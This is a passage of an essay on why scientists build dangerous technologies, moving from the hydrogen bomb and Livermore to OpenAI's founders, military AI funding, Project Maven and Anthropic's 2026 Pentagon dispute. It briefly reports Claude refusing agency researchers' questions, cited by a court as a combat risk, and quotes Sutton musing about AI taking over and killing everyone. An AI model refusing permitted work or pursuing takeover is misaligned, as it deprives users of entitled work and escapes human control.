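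A good design mattered for more than its beauty. The majority had argued in 1949 that the weapon might prove impossible, and that the Soviet Union might not manage it within a decade. The discovery of a workable method weakened both arguments, since Soviet physicists could find it too. But it did not answer the charge of genocide or affect the committee's claim that ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

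Oppenheimer's statements from the time are no easier to reconcile. Polenberg reprints a letter of 21 October 1949 to James Conant, another member of the committee, in which Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. Nine days later he signed the statement that it should never be produced. Under cross-examination, excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he admitted that this statement opposed the programme itself, not just a rushed version of it. He may have meant research in the letter and production in the statement, or Conant, who drafted the statement, and the others may have changed his mind.

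He also gave the board a good reason to distrust the idea of building a weapon first and deciding later whether to use it. He said his moral objections developed when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. He added that there was a sharp distinction in principle between developing a weapon and using it, but that the country had not observed it in practice.

York later considered whether the United States could safely have held back. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead regardless. In the worst case he found plausible, it would have tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. The United States, alarmed by a smaller Soviet test in 1953, would have tested its own between September 1955 and April 1956. York argued that a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large stock of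 weapons takes years and the Americans already had plenty of atomic bombs. He thought the Soviet Union would more likely have taken until 1957 or later, since it would not have had the American test of 1952 as evidence that a much better design existed.

York wrote with hindsight, and his dates are guesses. But the advisers had already made his central point in 1949, when they wrote that the existing stock of atomic bombs was a sufficient answer to a Soviet Super. Supporters of the Super said that holding back might amount to surrender. If York's reasoning had prevailed, the pressure they felt would have looked more like a choice.

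### How Livermore made the work feel right

After the war, designing nuclear weapons became an ordinary career, and the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wanted to know why graduates chose it. He had been a peace activist but was struck by how much he liked a weapons scientist he had debated, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). Towards the end of the Cold War, he moved to Livermore, near San Francisco, to study the scientists at its weapons laboratory.

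He had no security clearance, so he could not follow them to work. Instead, he lodged with laboratory employees, went to their churches, joined their basketball and baseball teams, and collected their life stories. One scientist gave him the names of five colleagues, who led him to dozens more.

In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson says he had expected the scientists to be right-wing Republicans but found more liberals than conservatives. Some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about 70 per cent were active Christians. When he asked why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the lasers and the supercomputers. They hardly mentioned politics, and none said they had longed to design bombs. A professor who had taught several of them told him that his gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the ruthless and competitive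 ones became professors. That is only one teacher's impression, but it counts against the idea that dangerous work attracts the biggest egos.

The designers had a moral case for their work. They believed that nuclear weapons prevented war and would never be used. Some thought them more ethical than landmines or napalm, because those exist to hurt people. One told Gusterson that he was proud to have saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war. They were mostly confident that Western countries could be trusted with nuclear weapons and that countries like Iran could not.

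Many also told him he was lucky to be talking to them because they, unlike their colleagues, thought about the ethics of their work. He heard this so often that he concluded the scientists were thinking about ethics but had nowhere to discuss it. An employee with doubts could easily have believed that nobody else had any. Rotblat's impression that most of his colleagues had no scruples may have had a similar cause.

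The work itself took up much of their attention. In a 2008 interview with Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, Gusterson described how designers competed for a place on the test schedule. Those who won a place might work 70 or 80 hours a week as the date approached. By the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million, and the laboratories ran about eighteen a year. New designers trained as apprentices until they earned a test of their own. Everyone called what they were testing a device, never a bomb. Many felt a letdown when a test was over.

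Gusterson argues in *Nuclear Rites*, his book about Livermore, that newcomers became weapons scientists as the laboratory reshaped their beliefs, vocabulary, fears and even what excited them. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reproduces the passage. But Gusterson also quotes Donald King, a laboratory administrator who left and joined the anti-nuclear movement. King believed that most people had taken the job, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good, and that most had never thought much about its morality.

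Gusterson's evidence suggests that incentives brought people in and socialisation helped them feel good about staying. It cannot rule out selection, the possibility that those who joined were already comfortable with weapons work. He had only the scientists' own memories of what they believed before they arrived, and people tend to remember their past beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were.

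The history of the laboratories is clearer evidence that institutions can outlast the reasons for them. Gusterson (2005) wrote that in the 1970s and 1980s the organisation that designed and tested weapons was already growing while its scientific achievements shrank, with designers making small improvements to known types. The Cold War then ended, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. Yet Gusterson showed in his talk that inflation-adjusted spending on weapons research and development had risen above its Cold War average. Much of the money paid for simulations and salaries. The laboratories had accepted an end to testing in return for more money to maintain existing weapons without tests. Old warheads do need maintenance, so the budget is not simply evidence of an organisation protecting itself, but the laboratories stayed open after losing both their main enemy and the most exciting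 part of the job.

### Why missiles kept getting more accurate

An institution can also keep a technology developing in one direction by persuading people that this direction is inevitable. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers expect a trend to continue, so they plan for it, and their plans keep it going.

He found a simple case in supercomputers. For about two decades, people in the industry expected speeds to rise tenfold every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, therefore decided to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told the designer that new chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to gain the remaining factor of two and a half. The forecast gave him a target, but it also discouraged him from aiming much higher, since a faster machine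 would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

Missile guidance followed the same pattern. Very accurate nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos, which may tempt a country to strike first. MacKenzie wrote that some people who thought this dangerous felt unable to oppose greater accuracy because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their silence helped make it possible. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie attributes the improvement in accuracy to particular pressures and political decisions, not to a natural course of technical change.

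He did not claim that believing in a technology is enough to make it work. Many predictions fail because of physical limits or because customers will not pay. The belief matters most when a technology could keep improving but someone has to decide to fund it. An engineer who is worried about the technology but assumes it will be funded anyway has little reason to object.

Some writers have begun to apply this to AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences, even if it doesn't. For example, if every AI company expects its rivals to train a much larger model and plans its own next model accordingly, the larger models will arrive roughly on schedule, and each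 company will take this as proof that it was right.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear case is most useful as a warning that people may stay after their reason for joining has gone. Fear of a German bomb brought scientists to Los Alamos, but only one, Joseph Rotblat, left when that fear ended. An AI researcher who works at a frontier company because a less careful rival might otherwise win should be able to say what evidence would make them leave. Without such a condition, the fear could last indefinitely, because there can always be another rival. Neel Nanda's condition for leaving Google DeepMind depends on his own judgement of his work, which makes it harder to check than Rotblat's, which depended on whether Germany had a bomb project.

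The Livermore designers' main comfort was telling themselves that the weapon existed in order not to be used. AI builders can't say the same, because AI companies want people to use their systems as much as possible. But AI can help with medicine, research and much ordinary work, while the advisers of 1949 could see no peaceful use for the Super. That makes AI easier to defend, and it means the public would lose more by giving it up.

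War also set the nuclear scientists apart from AI developers. Rotblat wrote that people seem to abandon their moral ideas once fighting begins, and he could not promise that he would behave differently if the same situation arose again. People who build AI for commercial companies in peacetime face less of that pressure. Their position is closer to that of the scientists of 1949, who had a rival but were not at war with it, and who did object.

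AI researchers can also speak more freely than Rotblat could, as Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who publicly endorsed his warning did. So if they stay in their jobs, it is less likely to be because they don't know that others share their doubts.

Government ownership of the bomb affected what the scientists' objections could achieve. The American government employed the bomb's makers through contractors and decided what they would build. Truman could have accepted his advisers' recommendation and stopped the American programme, whatever the Soviet Union did. No chief executive has that power over AI, because a company that stops leaves its competitors free to continue. But a government can regulate AI companies it does not own, whereas in 1950 the American government was the builder, the customer and the judge.

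The nuclear record is least useful for understanding the role of money. Rotblat's colleagues worried about their careers, and a physicist who left Los Alamos might lose a promotion or a good reference. King mentioned good pay. But nobody at Los Alamos or Livermore held shares that would rise in value if the bomb worked. Many employees of AI companies do hold shares in their employer, so a researcher who persuades the company to slow down may reduce the value of their own and their colleagues' shares.

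## How much of it is ego?

"Ego" covers several motives that have little in common. A scientist may want to know whether something works, to earn colleagues' admiration, or to do it first. A founder may believe that a dangerous technology is safer in their own hands. These motives should lead to different behavior. A curious scientist would work without an audience, and would be nearly as happy to read the answer in someone else's paper. A person who wants admiration cares who hears about the result. Someone who wants to be first would hate to lose even to a careful rival, while someone who only wants the technology in safe hands would be relieved if that rival won, and should accept limits on their own power too.

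### The pull of discovery

The best-known statement of curiosity as a motive in AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's systems possible. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports a conversation he had that year, while working for Google, with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

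Hinton's 2015 answer is more convincing than most because he didn't cite respectable reasons such as curing diseases. But scientists also treat curiosity as a respectable reason when they talk to one another, and his wording echoed Oppenheimer's remark about the "technically sweet" hydrogen bomb. He also did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he later told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". His answer therefore suggests that curiosity can outweigh a harm that seems distant and would be committed by governments, but it doesn't show that curiosity would have outweighed an expectation of human extinction within his lifetime.

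Many of his colleagues also thought the danger was too far off to matter. After early attempts to build a whole mind failed, researchers turned to narrower problems such as vision and speech, and questions about what would happen if they succeeded came to seem distant or even silly. A few years before Hinton's remark, Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main professional association, brought researchers together in California to discuss those questions. Bart Selman, who helped run the panel on long-term consequences, told The New Yorker that people found the subject interesting but academic, because they didn't think it would happen. People can underestimate a risk without being vain, and these researchers did so partly because they were modest about what their field could do.

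Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has called the creation of beings much more intelligent than people "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him asking whether it would be so bad if AI took over and killed everyone, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Sutton's ambition has not kept him from recognizing the danger, but he objects to it less than most people would.

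### What colleagues admire

Researchers also want other researchers to think well of them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists several forces behind AI that pursues goals with little human direction, including scientific curiosity, prestige, profit, military advantage and weak regulation. It describes a "prestige race" in which researchers compete for publications and grants, companies compete for talent by producing impressive work, and countries show off what they can do. The list is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples, including the remarks by Hinton and Sutton, and does not measure how much prestige matters compared with money.

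*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a 2022 study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, came closer to measuring what the field rewards. It examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only 15 per cent explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible negative effects. The papers mostly justified the work by its performance, novelty and similar technical merits.

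These figures are out of date, because the sample ends before 2020, when one of the two conferences began asking for statements about social impact. Researchers may also have thought about harm without mentioning it in their papers. But the study shows that they could reach the top of the field without writing about harm, as Merton's account of what science rewards would suggest.

In 2025 a doctoral student described to Field and colleagues the fear of being taken for a crackpot. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had told The New Yorker that this fear helped explain why there had been so little serious work on catastrophic risk. The wish for recognition may therefore have delayed the field's attention to the danger.

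The founders of OpenAI told one another that a new company also needed recognition for practical reasons. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing the others of betraying its charitable mission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that came out in the lawsuit and others that OpenAI chose to publish. The emails are more useful than most interviews because the founders were not writing for the public, though they were often trying to persuade or reassure one another.

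In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI had to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented researchers would "sit up and take notice". A month earlier Sutskever had written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". The founders may well have enjoyed the admiration, but even a founder who didn't care about it would have had to seek it, because researchers could choose to work for Google instead.

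### Getting there before Google

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman might have said this because he wanted the glory for himself, or because he distrusted Google. Musk's messages are similarly ambiguous. In February 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because, in his view, it wanted one mind to rule the world. Two years later he warned that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". That is a worry about one's own importance, which would matter much less to someone who only wanted AI to turn out well.

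Altman promised that the new laboratory would support regulation, and he and Musk had discussed a public letter on the subject. But in June 2015 Altman suggested holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way. Although he may have been right that more people would support it then, he put joining the race to build AI ahead of trying to restrain it.

By 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that to build AI safely, OpenAI needed "the best AI results each year" and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. In January 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed growing from 100 staff at the end of that year to 900 two years later. He could see the danger of racing and still plan to expand because he thought OpenAI was the only organisation on course to solve safety,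 at least in broad outline, within three years, though nobody did.

Musk came closest to admitting that he wanted to take part whatever happened. In June 2025, when he already had his own AI company, xAI, he said that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was coming with or without him. Given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, he said, he would "rather be a participant". *Making Sense of the Death Race* also quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. Someone who thinks he can't change the outcome has no safety reason to join in, so Musk seems to have wanted to be present partly for its own sake.

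### Whose hands are safe

The belief of OpenAI's founders in their own good intentions caused their worst quarrel. By 2017 they had decided that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work, would take billions of dollars, so they discussed setting up a company that could take investors' money. According to a timeline from OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded most of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his own email of 13 September 2017, however, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people.

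A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might use AGI to become a dictator. They shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become one. Musk had told them he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They asked Altman why he wanted the title so much, since his reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

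Sutskever and Brockman also criticised themselves. They had let the prospect of financial returns influence them, and they had not thought seriously about who would control AGI because the idea of succeeding "seemed so hubristic". Like the researchers in California, they had neglected a danger out of something closer to modesty than vanity.

Altman testified about the same events at the 2026 trial, telling the jury that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that others could not yet see were wise. When his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he said perhaps it should pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman also testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About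 ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

Both men had much to gain from making the other look selfish. Sutskever is a better witness, because he had fallen out with Altman too. He testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", which agrees with what he had written nine years earlier. He also confirmed writing a memo in 2023 in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that year, but he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, testified that he had resisted the board's oversight. Altman denied being dishonest. He told the court that the founders had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions.

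Someone who sincerely wants AI in safe hands should apply the same rule to themselves as to others. Musk did not do so consistently. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that his company xAI was for-profit. Altman's original plan would have shared power among only five people. In 2015 he suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technology figures decide how to use the technology whenever it was unclear what would be good for the world.

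Brockman's private notes are the most candid evidence, and they suggest more than one motive. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the founders' only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reports that the judge quoted these lines in the order that sent the case to trial. OpenAI responded with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In November 2017 Brockman wrote that if the founders could raise the money themselves, they would have shown Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". In the same entry he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn the nonprofit into a company without him.

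Within about two months, one man wrote that he wanted money, independence and a victory over a rival, and also that he wanted to behave decently. Each side in the lawsuit chose the passages that helped its case, so counting them would not show which motive was strongest. The court did not settle the matter either, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

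### Where personality made a difference

Personality probably most affected how many companies competed to build AI. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. By his account, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his testimony that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google.

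This story suits Musk, and Altman's email of May 2015 shows that Altman proposed the laboratory to him. But Musk provided most of OpenAI's early money. If he had got on better with Page, it might have started much smaller or not at all.

More rivals followed when Musk founded xAI, seven former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on a few powerful people "and their personal rivalries", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). A founder who sincerely believes that existing companies are not safe enough can still make the race worse by starting another, because the others gain a competitor.

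Personality mattered less to OpenAI's search for private investment, since a humbler chief executive would have faced the same computing costs. In 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all favoured some kind of for-profit company, but fell out over who would control it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that progress depended mainly on computing power and that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google.

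AI development also did not depend on this group of founders. By 2015 Google had bought DeepMind, and large technology companies were hiring researchers so fast that academics worried about losing their best people. Without OpenAI, Google might have felt less pressure to hurry, but it would hardly have stopped. The founders' emails are also weak evidence of what motivates the thousands of engineers who have joined these companies since, most of whom will never control one.

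Emails and testimony cannot show what a more modest person would have done in the founders' place. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that such a person would not have become a founder. It argues that AI companies' leaders are people who could convince themselves that building superintelligence would be all right, and that they are not unusually reckless. Some people in 2015 thought superintelligence might be very hard to make safe but, according to the paper, none of them founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares had spoken to many of the future leaders beforehand, which gives them some basis for this claim, but they are campaigning to stop the work and cannot know what the founders privately believed. If they are right, replacing one confident founder would have achieved little, because the candidates with the most serious doubts would have turned the job down.

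## How do military funding and military customers draw AI researchers in?

The US Department of Defense was funding AI research decades before anyone founded a frontier AI company. Many AI researchers don't want to work on weapons, but military money can still reach them in two ways. An agency may fund basic research that the researcher sees only as a technical problem, and someone else finds a military use for it years later. Or the armed forces may buy a finished product from a company whose engineers joined to build something else.

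### Grants for basic research

An academic who would refuse to design a weapon may accept military money for basic research with a clear conscience, because such research aims at knowledge rather than a particular product. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) argues that the "basic research" label gives researchers "moral wiggle room" while the funding steers their work towards war.

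They studied grant solicitations, in which an agency describes the research it hopes to fund and invites proposals. They downloaded 46,175 from a public database and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. They then discarded everything that was not a PDF, which left 7,187 documents issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search the text, sort passages by theme and match successive editions of the same solicitation. Then they read a selection closely, including those for three long-running programmes of basic research.

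In the 2024 call for one of these programmes, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, officials invited ambitious "blue sky" research and quoted a definition of basic research as work without specific applications in mind. They immediately added that the research must relate to long-term national security needs, and they wanted the fellowship to train students for the defence workforce. In another basic-research call, the Army Research Office invited historically Black colleges to study lidar, which maps surroundings with laser light, and said it could help target field artillery.

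Military funding can draw researchers in without deceiving them. A researcher who wants a grant looks for a problem they already find interesting and explains in the proposal how the answer might help the armed forces. They may regard that explanation as a formality. But the agency chooses which problems to fund, and it gets to know the people who could later do the applied work.

Widder and colleagues also describe a habit that keeps research funded, which they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a method's success, then say more research is needed because it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions. In 2021, for example, they praised reinforcement learning for its success at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems. They were harsher about deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, complaining in 2017 and 2018 of its "crippling fragility"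 and excluding it from several funding calls. From about 2020 officials wrote as though military AI was inevitable, while still listing many of the same weaknesses. Donald MacKenzie had found a similar belief in inevitability among the people who made missiles more accurate.

Researchers also influenced the military. New techniques appeared in military funding calls soon after academics made them popular, which is why Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment".

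They chose which documents to read closely and did not measure how common their examples are. A solicitation also shows only what an agency hoped to fund, not which projects won, whether they produced a weapon, or what the researchers thought they were doing. The claim that the label eases people's consciences is plausible, but testing it would require asking them.

### Did the money change the science?

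Historians have had a similar debate about physics. In a 1987 article on the research that led to the laser, Paul Forman argued that Cold War military funding had redirected American physics towards the techniques and devices the armed forces wanted, while physicists still believed they chose their own problems. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that physics had no natural direction from which the money could divert it. In his view, physicists had helped build the system that funded them and used it to do research they valued.

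Nobody can observe what the physicists would have studied with a different funder, so the dispute is hard to settle. But it affects how to judge AI researchers today. If Forman was right, a researcher's feeling of independence is poor evidence that the funder has no influence. On Kevles's account, researchers have more freedom, and so more responsibility for how they use the money.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, focus more on what AI researchers owe to the people whom AI-enabled weapons harm than on who controlled whom. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to an injustice or benefits from it without controlling it or directly doing the harm. They say the term describes a position and is not an accusation. They ask researchers to refuse military money where they can, but they accept that a doctoral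 student, especially one from abroad, has less room to refuse than a tenured professor.

They consider the matter urgent because military budgets are growing. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, according to figures they cite. That increase probably overstates the growth in actual spending, because potential value includes money the department may never spend. Widder and colleagues cite an estimate that the department's spending on AI nearly tripled over the same period.

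The idea of implication explains how people can share responsibility for a weapon they never intended to help build. But it covers so many people that it is little help in judging how much each of them contributed. The chief scientist of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled drones, used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory. By this definition he is implicated, and so is an academic whose published method Helsing's engineers happen to read.

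### Google and Project Maven

Employees may learn that they are doing military work only after their managers have signed the contract. In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, a pilot programme to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract. The following year thousands of employees signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". Some staged a walkout and several resigned, according to *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). In response, Google's managers said they would not renew the contract and promised that the company would not support the use of AI in weapons.

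Google also dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. A RAND study plan on omb.report lists the withdrawal among the effects of this kind of opposition. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* puts the contract's value at $10 billion and notes that Microsoft and Amazon kept bidding. Microsoft won it in 2019 despite protests from some of its employees. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued that the company should support the people who defend the country and that taking part would give it a say in how they used the technology.

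The protest changed what Google did, but it did not stop Maven. The engineers who refused in 2018 kept their own work out of the system and perhaps delayed it, but the software company Palantir became the main contractor. By 2026 its Maven system was using Anthropic's Claude to rank targets in the American war with Iran and to draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times reporting quoted in Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that humans made the lethal decisions.

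In February 2025 Google removed its promise about weapons from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In April 2026 Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon worth $200 million. According to Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest* (2026), officials may use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. The terms exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance without human oversight and control, but Google cannot veto lawful operations and must adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

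More than 600 employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, asked Google CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work because they could not know how the military used their work. This time the managers did not agree. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned and told the BBC that the company's military work made her ashamed to work there. Researcher Andreas Kirsch also left, because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified settings. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reports both departures.

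Any explanation of why a staff protest at Google worked in 2018 and another failed in 2026 is partly guesswork. The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the first, and several other companies had permission to put their AI on the same classified networks, so Google's refusal would have mattered less to the Pentagon. Google's managers had also just seen the government punish a competitor for setting conditions.

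### Anthropic's refusal

That competitor was Anthropic, which won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Claude was the first frontier model the military approved for classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the company argued current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone. When Pentagon officials asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic kept both restrictions. The officials replied that a private vendor should not dictate how the armed forces use what they buy.

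Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

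Employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. NewsGhana's *Tech Workers Rebel as Pentagon Blacklists Anthropic Over AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their managers to resist the Pentagon's demands. Within hours of the order against Anthropic, however, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had signed a Pentagon deal, which he said contained the same two limits. OpenAI had accepted the phrase "any lawful purpose" and relied on technical safeguards and human oversight, whereas Anthropic had insisted on explicit prohibitions. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether OpenAI negotiated skilfully or accepted limits that will be easier to get around.

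Anthropic sued, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

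After its refusal, Anthropic lost its military contracts and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in business. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). With so many other customers, Anthropic evidently had no economic need to meet the Pentagon's demand, though a start-up that sold mainly to the military might not have survived refusing it.

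The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relays a report that the armed forces were still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran after their break with Anthropic, because it was so deeply embedded in their systems. Anthropic had objected to two uses and accepted others that many of the Google protesters would have rejected.

On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the Anthropic case (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those restrictions would be much broader than the two at the centre of the lawsuits.

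### How many would do the work?

Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted to know whether the people who object in protest letters were typical. In spring 2020 they emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies and received 160 responses. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

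Willingness to take part depended heavily on the type of project. Each respondent read about a hypothetical contract with a randomly assigned purpose. 86 per cent were willing to work on it when it would help predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42 per cent when it would give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. Only about twenty people saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but humanitarian projects were clearly more popular.

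Respondents most often chose interesting problems from a list of benefits. A majority also said they would be more willing if the money funded only basic research, which gives some support to Widder and colleagues' claim that the label "basic research" reassures people. Greater foreign threats would make 40 per cent of those who were positive more willing, but only 9 per cent of those who were negative, so the appeal to national security seems to have worked mainly on people who were already positive.

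People who had worked for an employer with defence contracts were more positive, especially if they had worked on the project themselves. The experience may have changed their minds, or people with objections may have avoided such employers.

A larger survey by the research organisation RAND found similar attitudes among 1,178 software engineers, including staff of large technology companies and defence contractors, between December 2020 and April 2021. Nearly 90 per cent thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. But 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. An engineer can support the armed forces and still agree with the limit on autonomous weapons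 that Anthropic defended. Only about one in a hundred of the people RAND approached replied. Both surveys also took place before the present generation of AI and the Iran war, so they are a better record of opinion at the time than of opinion now.

The most recent evidence is *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 per cent had no concern about the military using their work and 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. On average, respondents ranked pay as the most important of the listed factors in choosing a job and ethics as the least important, below location and workplace culture.

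The researchers asked students to explain applications that conflicted with their stated concerns. Those worried about military uses often said that it depended on which team they joined. One said they would have felt differently if the companies "directly developed arms". This distinction is easy to draw at a large technology company, where most employees don't work on military projects. Other students said they needed any job they could get, and one said they would take an internship from Satan to avoid homelessness. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that Google's protesters could afford their position because of their AI salaries. He meant this as a criticism, but it also suggests that the best-paid engineers are the most able to refuse military work.

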